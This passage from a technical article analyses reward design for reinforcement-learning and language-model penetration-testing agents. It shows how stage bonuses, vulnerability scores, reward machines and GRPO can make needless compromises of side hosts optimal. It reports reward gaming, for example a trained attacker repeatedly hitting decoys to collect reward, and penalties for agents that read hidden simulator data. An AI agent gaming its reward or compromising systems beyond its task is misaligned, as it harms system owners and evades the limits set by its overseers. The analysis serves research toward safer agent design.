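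Penalizing each action would not necessarily prevent these compromises. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 per action but lets the attacker wait without penalty. Taking a host then carries a total penalty of 3, so a user machine is worth taking only if the attacker can hold it for more than 30 steps. The optimal attacker takes one side host in an episode of 30 steps, two in an episode of 50 and all seven in an episode of 100. Lengthening the episodes to give the agent more time to reach the server therefore also makes more needless compromises optimal, even if the reward stays the same.

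Rewriting the holding reward as a potential loses the encouragement it gives. To yield 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99, a compromised user machine would need a potential of −10. The attacker would lose 9.9 on taking the machine, receive 0.1 on each step it held it, and receive 10 on the last step, when the potential returned to zero. These amounts cancel out after discounting, but the large initial loss would discourage a learning agent from taking any host, including the pivots. A designer who wants to encourage progress should give each pivot host a positive potential.

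### How a defender changes the verdict

A defender that cleans hosts quickly reduces the attacker's reward for holding them. If it restores a user machine after two steps, the attacker has received only 0.2. But when the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the defender's score, the attacker also gains 1 from the restoration. The total of 1.2 equals the reward for 12 steps of undisturbed control. Such an attacker has an incentive to break into unimportant machines just to make the defender restore them, and would get more reward against a defender that reacts every time. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the restoration penalty out of the attacker's reward, but the game is then no longer zero-sum.

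Compromising a side host can also help the attacker reach its target by distracting the defender. In CAGE 2, the defender takes one action per step, at the same time as the attacker, so while it restores a user machine, it can't restore an enterprise host on the way to the operational server. If the diversion allows the attacker to cause the impact sooner or for longer, compromising the user machine raises the task return and is not goal-irrelevant. Whether a compromise is goal-irrelevant therefore depends on the defender as well as on the network. Compromising the same machine may help against a defender that responds to every alarm but not against one that protects only the server.

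The most recent competition, *CAGE Challenge 4*, scores the defender on whether users can do their work. An attacker trained on the negative of that score gains from a compromise if it disrupts that work, not from holding the host alone. The number of hosts it compromises would still be a poor measure of needless break-ins, because the simulator sometimes gives the attacker a new foothold when a simulated user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised machine. The attacker does not choose those compromises, so changing its reward might not remove them.

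## Rewards from expert knowledge: stage bonuses, vulnerability scores and reward machines

Experienced testers know roughly how an attack proceeds, which weaknesses are serious and where the valuable machines tend to be. Several research groups have written this knowledge into the reward. Some give a bonus for each stage of the attack, some score each vulnerability, and one uses a small automaton to track subgoals. The attack agents below all keep these rewards at the end of an episode, so whether unneeded compromises become optimal depends on the size of the rewards and the layout of the network.

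### Stage bonuses on a single host

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents that attack one host at a time. The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for compromising the host with the right exploit, 100 for gathering information about it, such as its operating system or running services, and −10 for a wrong or illogical action. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The reward values are experts' subjective estimates, and Zhou and colleagues concede that there is no objective standard for the best strategy to check them against.

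They do not say whether the agent can earn the 100 more than once for the same information. Suppose it can, γ is 0.99, and the agent already knows which exploit works. Using that exploit at once returns 1,000, while repeating a scan for 99 steps and compromising the host on the 100th returns about 6,670. If each piece of information earns the reward only once and there are four pieces, collecting all four before compromising the host returns about 1,355. In both cases the optimal agent gathers more information than it needs, because a scan earns 100 and delaying the 1,000 by one step loses only 10.

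The reported results suggest that the information bonus does not repeat. Zhou and colleagues moved trained agents to hosts with the same vulnerability but a different configuration. Agents trained with a standard method then compromised 44 per cent of the hosts, and their average return fell by 624. Agents trained on three additional synthetic hosts compromised 83 per cent, and their return fell by 172. In both cases the loss is close to 1,000 for each failure. If scans paid repeatedly, an agent that failed could still collect thousands by scanning until time ran out. (It's also possible that the bonus does repeat and the agents never learned to exploit it.)

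These rewards can't lead the agent to compromise an unneeded host, because the simulated task contains only the target. At worst, they make the agent scan the target too much. The three-question test gives a verdict of needless scanning because the agent keeps the bonuses, there is no potential to discount, and an extra scan brings a reward far above the threshold of 10.

Applying the same bonuses to every host on a network would instead reward the agent for compromising hosts it does not need. Suppose each host takes two scans and one exploit, all successful, and the episode ends when the agent compromises the target. Attacking the target directly returns 100 + 99 + 980 = 1,179, while attacking one side host first returns 2,323. For the direct attack to remain optimal, it would have to return about 39,700. The penalty of 10 does not prevent this, because the reward does not treat a successful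 break-in on a side host as wrong or illogical. A designer who extends a single-host reward to a network therefore has to restrict the 1,000 bonus to the target.

### Severity and terrain

Other designers give each host a different reward, based on its vulnerabilities. The usual source is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of vulnerabilities. Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing*, start from such a reward. Their agent moves through an attack graph, whose vertices represent parts of the network and ways of moving between them. For arriving at a vertex, it receives

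Base Score + Exploitability Score/10.

The base score measures overall severity and the exploitability score measures how easy the attack is. The target is worth 100. Gangupantulu and colleagues then scale the rewards to rise from 0.01 at the start to the full amount at the target. Moving into a dead end brings a reward of −1. An action succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on whether CVSS rates the attack's complexity as low, medium or high.

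Because the exploitability score is divided by 10, difficulty affects the expected reward mainly through the chance of success. An attempt on a side vertex with a base score of 7.5, an exploitability score of 10 and low complexity has an expected reward of 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65 before scaling. For a vertex on the direct route with the maximum base score of 10, an exploitability score of 4 and high complexity, the figure is 0.3 × 10.4 = 3.12. The side vertex has more than twice the expected immediate reward, even though its vulnerability is less severe.

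The penalty for dead ends removes part of this incentive, because a side host that leads nowhere brings −1. But the penalty does not apply to a longer route that still leads to the target. If the agent is one certain step from the target and γ is 0.99, an extra vertex on the way is worth visiting when it brings more than 1. On the routes that Gangupantulu and colleagues report for the unmodified reward, the agent collected 221 over 62 moves, or about 2 per move without the 100 for the target.

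The rewards increase nearer the target, as a potential would, but the agent receives them on arrival and does not lose them on leaving, so they implement only half of the shaping formula. The state includes only the current vertex, not earlier visits, so an agent that returns to a vertex receives its reward again. A loop near the target could therefore be worth repeating, as it was for the simulated bicycle. Gangupantulu and colleagues remark that high average rewards show agents spending most of their time near the target. However, the agents' final routes took 62 to 91 moves, against a limit of 2,500, so those agents were not circling for long.

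The "terrain" in the title comes from military planning, where analysts study obstacles and key positions before an operation. Gangupantulu and colleagues treat firewalls as obstacles and compare two ways of representing them on a network of 122 hosts:

| | No firewall adjustment | Adjusted reward | Adjusted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 62 | 91 | 85 |
| Total reward | 221 | 179 | 237 |

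The first adjustment subtracts between 0.4 and 1.6 for encountering a firewall, depending on the protocol. Like a negative value for a honeypot, this penalty belongs in the task reward if the client wants the agent to avoid firewalls.

The second adjustment lowers the chance of getting through the firewall but doesn't change the reward, so shaping theory gives no grounds for objecting to it. For an easy attack and the least restrictive protocol, the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0072, or one success in about 139 attempts. Going around the firewall through extra hosts is then relevant to the goal, because the direct route hardly ever works.

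The last column also shows the problem with the underlying reward. Gangupantulu and colleagues attribute the rise from 221 to 237 to the larger number of moves, so they expect a longer attack to score higher. It would score lower with a task reward for the target and a penalty for each action. The graph has 955 vertices for 122 hosts, so not every extra move is an extra break-in, and the number of moves can't show how many hosts the agent compromised.

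By the three-question test, the agent keeps these rewards, and the reward for an extra vertex can exceed the threshold, so at γ = 0.99 the design can make a longer route optimal. At γ = 0.95, the delay would reduce the agent's return by 5, and most vertices would no longer be worth a detour because their average reward is 2.

### ShotFlex: severity multiplied by host value

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *ShotFlex*, also take the importance of the host into account. Their program searches for attack paths by simulating many possible continuations. For a host with value H and a vulnerability with exploitability score E, the reward is

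H × E + bonus for entering a new subnet, if the exploit works

−H × E, if it fails.

H runs from 1 for a temporary machine to 9 for a database server, and E from 0 to 10. The chance of success p depends on how reliable the exploit is, from 10 to 90 per cent. Leaving out the subnet bonus, an attempt therefore brings on average

H × E × (2p − 1).

This is positive whenever the exploit works more than half the time. The table applies it to hosts from the networks that Yu and colleagues tested.

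| Host | H | E | p | Average reward per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web server | 5 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary host | 3 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 24.0 |
| Database server | 9 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| Target in the ten-host network | 3 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 9.0 |
| Internal web server | 5 | 9.8 | 0.1 | −39.2 |

The database server is on the path to the target. If the ordinary host is a side host, an attempt on it still brings more reward than an attempt on the database server, because its exploit is more reliable. The agent can also take both. Taking the ordinary host first adds 24 to the reward and delays the database server and the target by one step, which loses less than 1 at γ = 0.99.

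Reaching the target earns less reward than reaching most of the hosts around it. A separate rule keeps the search directed at the target by giving a simulated path a total reward of zero if it does not get there within a set number of steps. Among the paths that reach the target, the search selects for the most reward, so the best path tends to leave enough steps to reach the target and use the rest on other hosts.

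The experiments fit this prediction closely. Yu and colleagues limited paths to three, four and seven hosts on their networks of 5, 10 and 20 hosts, and each path they found reached its limit. They observe that ShotFlex tries to use all its permitted steps because this earns a higher reward, and they consider this acceptable in penetration testing. This is unusually direct evidence that a reward lengthened the attack, although they do not count the unneeded hosts. The seven-host path includes the internal web server, whose exploit works only one time in ten, so the search may have given failures less weight than the averages above do.

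Yu and colleagues' rule for choosing the next action includes a deduction that grows with the depth of the path, and they say a user can make the search less aggressive by increasing it. If depth means the number of steps so far, the deduction is the same for every action available at that point, so increasing it can't change the choice. Adding a fixed penalty for each action to the reward would shorten paths more reliably. The penalty would have to be about 24 to make the ordinary host unattractive.

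Yu and colleagues say that testers try to get close to the target and obtain more assets on the way, which would make the host values part of the task. If only the target matters, the design fails the three-question test by a wide margin.

The designer could remove the incentive to compromise unneeded hosts by turning these scores into a potential, with Φ equal to the sum of H × E over all compromised hosts and zero at the end of the episode. But severity does not measure progress toward the target, so an easy side host would still raise the potential more than many pivot hosts would. The agent would learn to ignore that host only after enough episodes to discover that later shaping rewards cancel the gain. A potential based on distance to the target would be better where the designer knows the network layout.

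Yu and colleagues enumerated every path through their 20-host network in about 77 seconds, so an audit that ranks the paths with and without the added scores would be practical for a network of this size.

### Reward machines

A reward machine records where the agent is in the overall plan, which stage bonuses and severity scores do not. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite automaton that moves between a fixed set of states when certain events occur and specifies the reward for each move. In their example, an agent delivers coffee in an office. The automaton moves from its first state to a second when the agent gets the coffee, and ends with a reward of 1 when the agent delivers it. The agent sees the automaton's state as well as its surroundings, so the reward can depend on what it has already done and the problem remains a Markov decision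 process.

*Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (Li, Dai and Yan, 2024) applies the idea to CyberBattleSim in a system called DRLRM-PT. The simpler of its two reward machines divides the attack into three subgoals: find new credentials, use them to connect to a new host, and raise the agent's privileges there. After the third, the machine returns to an earlier subgoal, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its final goal. The more detailed machine adds discovering new hosts as the first subgoal.

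Both reward machines give the agent 1 each time it raises its privileges on a newly connected host and 10 when it reaches the final goal. It gets no reward for finding credentials or connecting to a host. These rewards are one-off bonuses that don't come from a potential, and no later penalty cancels them.

Li and colleagues compared two kinds of agent that received the same rewards. The first knew the reward machine's current state and learned a separate policy for each state, while the second was an ordinary agent without that information. On CyberBattleSim's standard chain and ToyCTF networks, they trained each agent for 100 episodes and tested it for 50. The table gives the number of actions per episode.

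| | Simpler machine, state known | Detailed machine, state known | Simpler machine, state hidden | Detailed machine, state hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, during training (mean) | 186 | 104 | 375 | 218 |
| Chain, after training (mean) | 23.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 | 767.5 |
| ToyCTF, during training (median) | 225 | 235 | 310 | 276 |
| ToyCTF, after training (median) | 206 | 211 | 336 | 305 |

Knowing the reward machine's state helped the agent in every comparison. Li and colleagues also conclude that the more detailed machine is better, and on the chain it clearly sped up training. The evidence from ToyCTF is weaker, because the detailed machine had a lower mean after training (295 actions against 329) but a slightly higher median.

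None of these figures shows whether the agents took hosts they did not need, because nearly every host in both networks is a pivot host. Li and colleagues are also ambiguous about the agent's aim, which they describe in one place as owning as many hosts as possible and in another as capturing the flags (hosts with sensitive data) in as few actions as possible. Under the first aim, hardly any compromise would count as unneeded.

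Taking the second aim as the task, the three-question test gives a close result. Actions have no penalty and γ is 0.9, so the threshold for a reward that takes one action is 0.1 × 10 = 1, exactly the size of the bonus. But a host normally takes more than one action. Suppose it takes three, for the side host and the goal host alike. The returns are then

direct: 0.81 × 10 = 8.10

side host first: 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 8.10 = 6.71.

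The direct attack is optimal, and it remains so however many equally hard side hosts there are. This depends on the low discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the same plans return 9.80 and 10.49, and the optimal agent takes every side host first. The verdict changes at a γ of about 0.965. (These are calculations from the published rewards; Li and colleagues did not vary γ in this way.)

### A potential from the machine itself

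A reward machine contains a rough plan of the task, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to compute a potential from it. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any event at each step, then use value iteration, a standard algorithm, to find the best return v(u) from every machine state u. The calculation is fast because it needs no information about the environment.

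An attack on one goal host might have three subgoals: find its credentials, connect to it, and gain full control. The agent earns a reward of 10 only for gaining full control, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best return is then 10 once the agent has connected, 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it has only the credentials, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at the start. The terminal state has a value of zero.

The natural choice is Φ = v, as in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which restates the method. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Φ = −v. Both are zero at the end, so the theorem applies to both, but the agent receives quite different shaping rewards:

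| Step | Φ = v | Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
| Any other action, before finding the credentials | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| Finding the credentials | 0 | 0 |
| Any other action, with the credentials | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Connecting to the goal host | 0 | 0 |
| Any other action, once connected | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Gaining full control | −10 | +10 |
| Discounted total, direct attack | −8.1 | +8.1 |
| Discounted total, side host first | −8.1 | +8.1 |

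If the agent first uses three actions on a side host, its task return falls from 8.10 to 5.90. The shaping totals are the same for both plans, so the difference remains 2.20 under either sign.

An action that achieves no subgoal, such as any action on the side host, brings a small loss with Φ = v and a small gain with Φ = −v. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Φ = −v and argue that it encourages progress because the gains are larger in later states, 0.90 after finding the credentials against 0.81 before. But they acknowledge that it also rewards an agent for ending the episode badly. In the coffee task, breaking a decoration ends the episode and brings a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. An attack agent that gave up at once would receive 8.1. Success would bring 16.2 in total, so giving up is still worse, but a learner that had never succeeded could not have learned that. Φ = v seems safer for attack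 agents, because failed episodes are common early in training.

The machine in this example advances only on events that concern the goal host, while the machines in DRLRM-PT respond to credentials and connections for any host. Value iteration on the simpler DRLRM-PT machine gives the same values, 8.1, 9 and 10, because it always allows for the next host being the last. The potential would therefore be the same at the first host of a long chain as at the last, and would not measure the agent's progress along the chain. To measure it, the designer would have to give each pivot host its own state.

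Adding this potential to DRLRM-PT would not remove the bonus of 1 for each host, either. By the theorem, the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and at γ = 0.99 that policy includes compromising the side hosts. The designer has to first remove the bonuses from the reward machine, leaving only the reward of 10, and then compute the potential from what remains.

The same calculation can be used to check a reward design quickly. At γ = 0.9, value iteration on DRLRM-PT's simpler machine gives a value of 10 for finishing and 9.1 for taking one more host and then finishing, so finishing is best. At γ = 0.99, never finishing is best. As long as unused credentials remain, the agent can earn 1 every two steps, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, if it continues forever. This overstates the incentive because a real network runs out of hosts, but the calculation would have revealed the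 problem before any training.

Reward machines can also lead to unneeded compromises if the agent learns each subgoal separately. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate policy for each move between machine states and rewards it for completing that move quickly. In the coffee task, the agent went to the nearest coffee station even when another was better placed for the delivery. An attack agent trained this way might compromise the nearest host that completes a subgoal and then need to compromise several more to reach the target from there. DRLRM-PT avoids this problem in principle, because its estimate for each subgoal includes the value of what comes next.

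It is uncertain whether a potential based on a reward machine would help attack agents. In two grid worlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that it sped up learning for agents that store a value for every state and action, but not for agents with a separate policy for each move between the machine's states. In a continuous world of moving balls, where the agents used neural networks, adding the potential made every method worse when they trained on several tasks at once. Attack simulators have discrete states like the grid worlds, but far too many to store individually, so their agents also use neural networks.

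## Language-model agents trained on whole attack episodes

The agents described so far choose from a fixed list of actions, and their learning algorithms can use the reward from each step. A language-model agent writes each command as text and reads the output before writing the next. Several research groups train such models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in its basic form scores whole attempts. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program adds up the rewards in each attempt. Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely.

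If attempt i has a total reward of Rᵢ, the number that drives the update is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

*ProAS* (2026) points out that every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes useless commands in successful attempts more likely and good commands in failed attempts less likely.

### The rewards in Pentest-R1

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages. In the first, the model learned from more than 500 expert walkthroughs, split into about 14,000 steps. It could earn 0.6 for correct formatting, 0.2 for the right step number and 1.0 for writing exactly the command the expert had used, with partial credit for a similar one. These rewards encourage imitation, so the model also learns any detour the expert took.

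In the second stage, the model practiced on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system. The rewards were:

- 1.0 for capturing the flag
- 0.1 for any other command that is valid and runs successfully
- −0.1 for a command that is malformed or fails
- −0.2 if the episode ends with a wrong flag

Each group had four attempts of eight turns, and the program added up the rewards without discounting.

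Kong and colleagues then tested the model on two sets of unfamiliar tasks, AutoPenBench and Cybench. They counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three tries.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Walkthroughs only | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Live exercises only | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Both | 24.2% | 15.0% |

The combination clearly helped on AutoPenBench, where the model went from solving one task to eight. Comparisons with other models are less certain, since GPT-4o solved seven of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine. Kong and colleagues did not train a version without the reward of 0.1 per command, so their results don't show whether the reward helped.

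By the three-question test, this reward makes unneeded commands optimal, because the agent keeps each 0.1 and, without discounting, an extra command that works doesn't reduce its other rewards. An agent that could capture the flag at once for a total of 1.0 earns 1.7 if it runs seven harmless commands first.

Listing a directory earns as much as compromising a machine, so the reward does not favor break-ins. But if an exercise contained a side host, each successful command against it would also earn 0.1. Kong and colleagues do not describe any check that a command was relevant to the task.

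They report that the trained model used 31 per cent fewer tokens (units of text) on Cybench than the untrained one, and attribute this to more direct solutions. This is only weak evidence against padding, because over 80 per cent of the trained model's tokens on Cybench were reasoning rather than commands.

### Why correct shaping cancels out

Now suppose a designer replaces the reward of 0.1 with a correct potential. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards in any attempt add up to −Φ(s₀), by the same cancellation that proves the theorem. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so every total changes by the same amount. The group average changes by that amount too, and the standard deviation stays the same. Therefore

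A′ᵢ = [(Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (average − Φ(s₀))] / standard deviation = Aᵢ.

Shaping leaves the advantages and the update unchanged. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which applies GRPO to problems such as finding short tours, states the underlying general property that the update does not depend on the scale or offset of the rewards within one problem.

The table shows this for four invented attempts, using Pentest-R1's reward values. The potential is −0.5 at the start and zero at the end. Each cell gives the attempt's total reward, followed by its advantage.

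| Attempt | Flag reward only | Flag reward and potential | Flag and command rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two valid commands, then the flag | 1.0 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.00) | 1.2 (+0.44) |
| Seven valid commands, then the flag | 1.0 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.00) | 1.7 (+1.25) |
| Eight valid commands, no flag | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−1.00) | 0.8 (−0.20) |
| Four valid and four failed commands, no flag | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−1.00) | 0.0 (−1.49) |

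The command rewards do change the advantages. The slower success gets almost three times the advantage of the faster one. A failed episode can even score higher than a successful one. An agent that makes three mistakes and then captures the flag gets a total of 0.7, while an agent that runs eight valid commands without capturing the flag gets 0.8.

In the simulators, a correct potential can speed up learning because the learner receives the shaping rewards one by one. That benefit disappears when training compares only episode totals. Any intermediate reward that affects this kind of training must change the differences between totals, so it can't come from a correct potential and the theorem doesn't cover it. It may still be harmless on a particular task, but the designer has to show that separately.

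The cancellation needs the theorem's usual conditions, which *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates for language-model agents. The shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the total reward, and the final potential must be zero. Copying a formula with γ = 0.99 into a program that adds up rewards without discounting would break the first condition. With negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, each extra step would then increase an attempt's total reward.

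The attempts must also share a starting state. If the program generated a new network for each attempt, Φ(s₀) would vary within the group and shift the advantages for reasons unrelated to what the agent did.

### Tiny bonuses in uniform groups

Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in command reward as much weight as capturing the flag. Suppose all four attempts capture the flag, the first three after two valid commands each and the last after three. With only the flag reward, the totals are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With the command reward, the totals are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3, and the advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last. The advantages would be the same if there were no command reward and only the last attempt had captured the flag.

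Reducing the bonus does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. A bonus of 0.001 gives practically the same advantages as one of 0.1. If the bonus were for compromised hosts, an agent that always reached its target would get a full-strength push toward taking more of them. A penalty for each action would reverse the push only if it exceeded the bonus for the extra actions. (This is a derivation from the formula, not a reported experiment.)

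The same amplification is useful when all attempts fail, since it gives the model something to learn from. A designer could keep part of that benefit by giving intermediate rewards only in groups without a success, but the model would still learn to collect those rewards on tasks it cannot yet solve.

A different precaution is to make the bonus conditional on success. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does this for mathematics and science questions. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the quality of the reasoning, so no failure can outrank a success. But a bonus for compromised hosts with the same condition would still favor successful attacks that compromised more of them.

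### Scoring each step separately

A single advantage is a crude signal for a long attempt, and *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that it often makes training unstable. Many recent methods therefore score each step separately. Shaping rewards can then affect training again, because the program no longer adds them all up before making the comparison.

One variant of GRPO compares each step's reward with the rewards that other attempts received at the same step number. Suppose a network has a pivot host, a side host and a goal worth 1, and the potential is 0.6 for each non-goal host the agent holds, with γ = 1 and no penalty for actions. In two attempts, the agent has already taken the pivot. In the first, it then takes the goal and receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the second, it takes the side host and receives 0.6, then takes the goal and receives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Both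 attempts total 1, so comparing totals would rate them equally, but comparing only the second step makes taking the side host look better. In the second attempt, the accumulated potential is subtracted on the final step, which makes capturing the goal look like a mistake.

If the program instead credits each step with all the rewards that follow it, both choices score 0.4 and the bias disappears, because the two attempts were in the same state when they diverged. *Back to the Definition* (2026) observes that attempts generally have different histories from the second step on, so their average is not a reliable baseline. Its remedy is to sample several next steps from the same history. Shaping cancels fully only if the program compares steps taken from the same state and credits each with later rewards.

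Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, score steps by potential differences and say that their method does not carry the theorem's guarantee. They group all the moments, across attempts, when the agent saw the same observation. The potential of an observation is the average return the agent earned from that point on. An action gets credit according to how much the potential rises, compared with other actions taken after the same observation. A good action in a failed attempt can earn credit if it led to an observation from which other attempts succeeded. Zheng and colleagues tested this on simulated household chores and online shopping, not on attacks.

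Their potential comes from task outcomes rather than a count of hosts, which should make it less likely to favor side hosts. Taking a side host does not raise the true value of the state unless it improves the chance of success. With a handful of attempts, however, the estimate of that value is noisy, so a side host that happens to appear in successful attempts would look like progress. The method again divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small accidental difference.

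Other work rewards language models for changes in estimated progress as they search for information. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn by how much it raises the likelihood a separate teacher model assigns to the right answer. Wang's *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* instead uses the likelihood assigned by the model being trained. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) scores the collected evidence after each turn and rewards the change in score from the previous turn.

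The abstract of *TIPS* describes its guidance as policy-invariant. This is a property of the reward, and it holds in training only if the credit-assignment method preserves it. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals*, the changes in score add up to the final score minus the initial one. Since the final score does not drop to zero, it would act as an additional reward for the outcome when totals are compared. That is reasonable when the score measures how useful the evidence is, but a score that counted compromised machines would reward compromising more of them.

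### Milestone rewards for security agents

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Mastermind*, reward an agent for the furthest milestone it reaches. They train one language model, the planner, to write a short strategy, which a second model, left unchanged, carries out. The task is to reproduce a known software flaw by making the program crash in a particular way. The seven milestones range in value from 0.5, for locating the relevant code, to 12, for causing the correct crash. Causing a different crash is worth 8. The reward is the logarithm of one plus the milestone's value, with small adjustments for length and for invalid or timed-out attempts. They compare strategies in groups of eight during training.

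Only the furthest milestone counts, so the agent can't gain by repeating an earlier one. The reward is a potential that isn't subtracted when the episode ends, so a failed attempt still earns some reward for partial progress. Each task has a single target, so there are no other hosts to compromise.

The wrong crash, the closest thing to an off-target success, earns 86 per cent of the reward for the right one after the logarithm is applied. When no strategy in a group succeeds, training can therefore favor the wrong crash. The results show no sign that the planner learned to prefer wrong crashes. With three models each carrying out the strategies on 200 tasks, wrong crashes fell from 62 with the untrained planner to 35 with the trained one, and correct crashes rose from 352 to 431.

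*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the number of successes. Its planner writes a strategy for a whole episode, and another model turns it into a program that attacks a simulated network guarded by a learning-based defender. In the CAGE 4 simulator, the strategy earns 0.05 for each successful scan, 0.1 for each user-level access, 0.3 for each root access and 0.2 for each disruption of a system. It loses 0.1 for each failed exploit and 0.05 for each invalid action. The planner makes only one decision per episode, so a correct potential would have no intermediate decisions to guide.

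Taking one more host from scan to root access earns 0.45, more than twice the reward for a disruption. If the goal were to disrupt one particular system, this reward would make it optimal to compromise every host the agent had time for. Masukawa and colleagues have the broader aim of lowering the defender's score. In CAGE 4, the attacker's reward and the defender's score had correlations between −0.87 and −0.94, so the reward matched that aim well. The reward still doesn't distinguish compromises that hurt the defender from those that merely accompanied them.

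Their tests in a second simulator, CyberWheel, provide evidence that such rewards can lead a language-model agent to attack the wrong machines. Attacking one of CyberWheel's decoys initially earned the same reward as attacking a real server, and the trained attacker repeatedly attacked decoys to collect it. The defender also earned rewards for the deception, so both sides' scores rose together. After Masukawa and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each interaction with a decoy, the attacker learned to avoid decoys.

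*Trident* is also the only one of these three security systems that explicitly penalizes breaking the rules. It subtracts 10 from a strategy's reward for each attempt in the strategy's code to read hidden simulator data, such as which hosts are decoys. Neither this penalty nor the one for decoys depends on whether the agent needed to compromise a real host. Apart from favoring short strategies, *Mastermind* penalizes only invalid formats and timeouts. *Pentest-R1* penalizes only failed commands and wrong flags. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, lists control over an agent's scope as a long-term goal and warns that rewards must not encourage unsafe shortcuts. Simulators already record which hosts an agent compromises, so a designer who knows which ones the goal requires could count the other hosts it compromised in every attempt and report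 that number alongside the success rate.

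## What shaping can repair and what it cannot

Several of the published designs pay one-off bonuses large enough to make side hosts worth taking. A designer can often keep the encouragement such a bonus gives and remove the incentive for unneeded compromises. The three-host network shows how. As before, the goal is worth 100, each action subtracts 1 and γ is 0.99. The designer has added a bonus of 5 for every host other than the goal. The threshold is 1.99, so the optimal agent takes the side host. (The figures for this network are again calculations, not results from trained agents.)

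### Repairing a bonus

The simplest repair is to use the potential already worked out for this network, now with a value of 5 for each non-goal host the agent holds. This works whenever the bonus depends only on the state. Other bonuses, such as a reward for novelty, are harder to rewrite. Novelty depends on what the agent has seen earlier in training, so no fixed function of the current state can reproduce the reward.

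Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a repair for these cases. The agent receives the bonuses as usual, and on the last step the program subtracts them all. It first multiplies each bonus by 1/γ for every step since the agent received it, so that the discounted total is zero. The method requires that the episode end and that the bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. The host bonus meets the second condition.

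Compounding makes this repair risky in long episodes. An agent that receives 5 on its first step and finishes on its 20th loses 6.05 at the end. If it finishes on its 500th step, roughly what an untrained agent might need on the small networks that Simon and colleagues used, it loses about 750. At their limit of 5,000 steps, the deduction would be about 3 × 10²². *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports this failure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with episodes of up to 4,500 steps. The final deductions reached about 10¹⁹, and the agent learned to stand still. With a potential, the deduction stays at 5 per host however long the episode lasts, so the potential is the better choice for a host bonus.

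In the follow-up *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose when to subtract each bonus. The program must subtract it exactly once in total, adjusted for discounting, and never before the agent has received it. They proved that the rewards built this way include every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies.

The test used a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. An exploration bonus shrank with each visit to the same position. In one setting, the bonus started at 0.025 and γ was 0.995. Wasting a turn then reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005 but earns a bonus of 0.0125 on the second visit, so stalling can be optimal. Agents trained with the plain bonus took 62 steps per episode on average. Subtracting the bonuses at the end of the episode reduced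 this to 51, and subtracting each one ten steps later reduced it to 38. Agents without any bonus hardly ever reached the goal within the 640 steps allowed. In a milder setting, where a wasted turn earned less bonus than the reward lost through delay, the plain bonus did little harm (37.3 steps, against 35.9 without it).

Subtraction at the end worked there only when the average bonus was also subtracted from every step. Without this adjustment, the agents in the first setting never learned the task, probably because the large final subtraction made the end of an episode look bad.

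### Correcting or fading the bonus

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduces a method that adjusts bonuses when they are given instead of subtracting them later. The agent keeps two estimates of future reward, one for the task and one for the bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy by the task estimate, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, the method reduces the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good for the task, but bonuses elsewhere would make it look worse, the method adds enough to its bonus to make up the difference.

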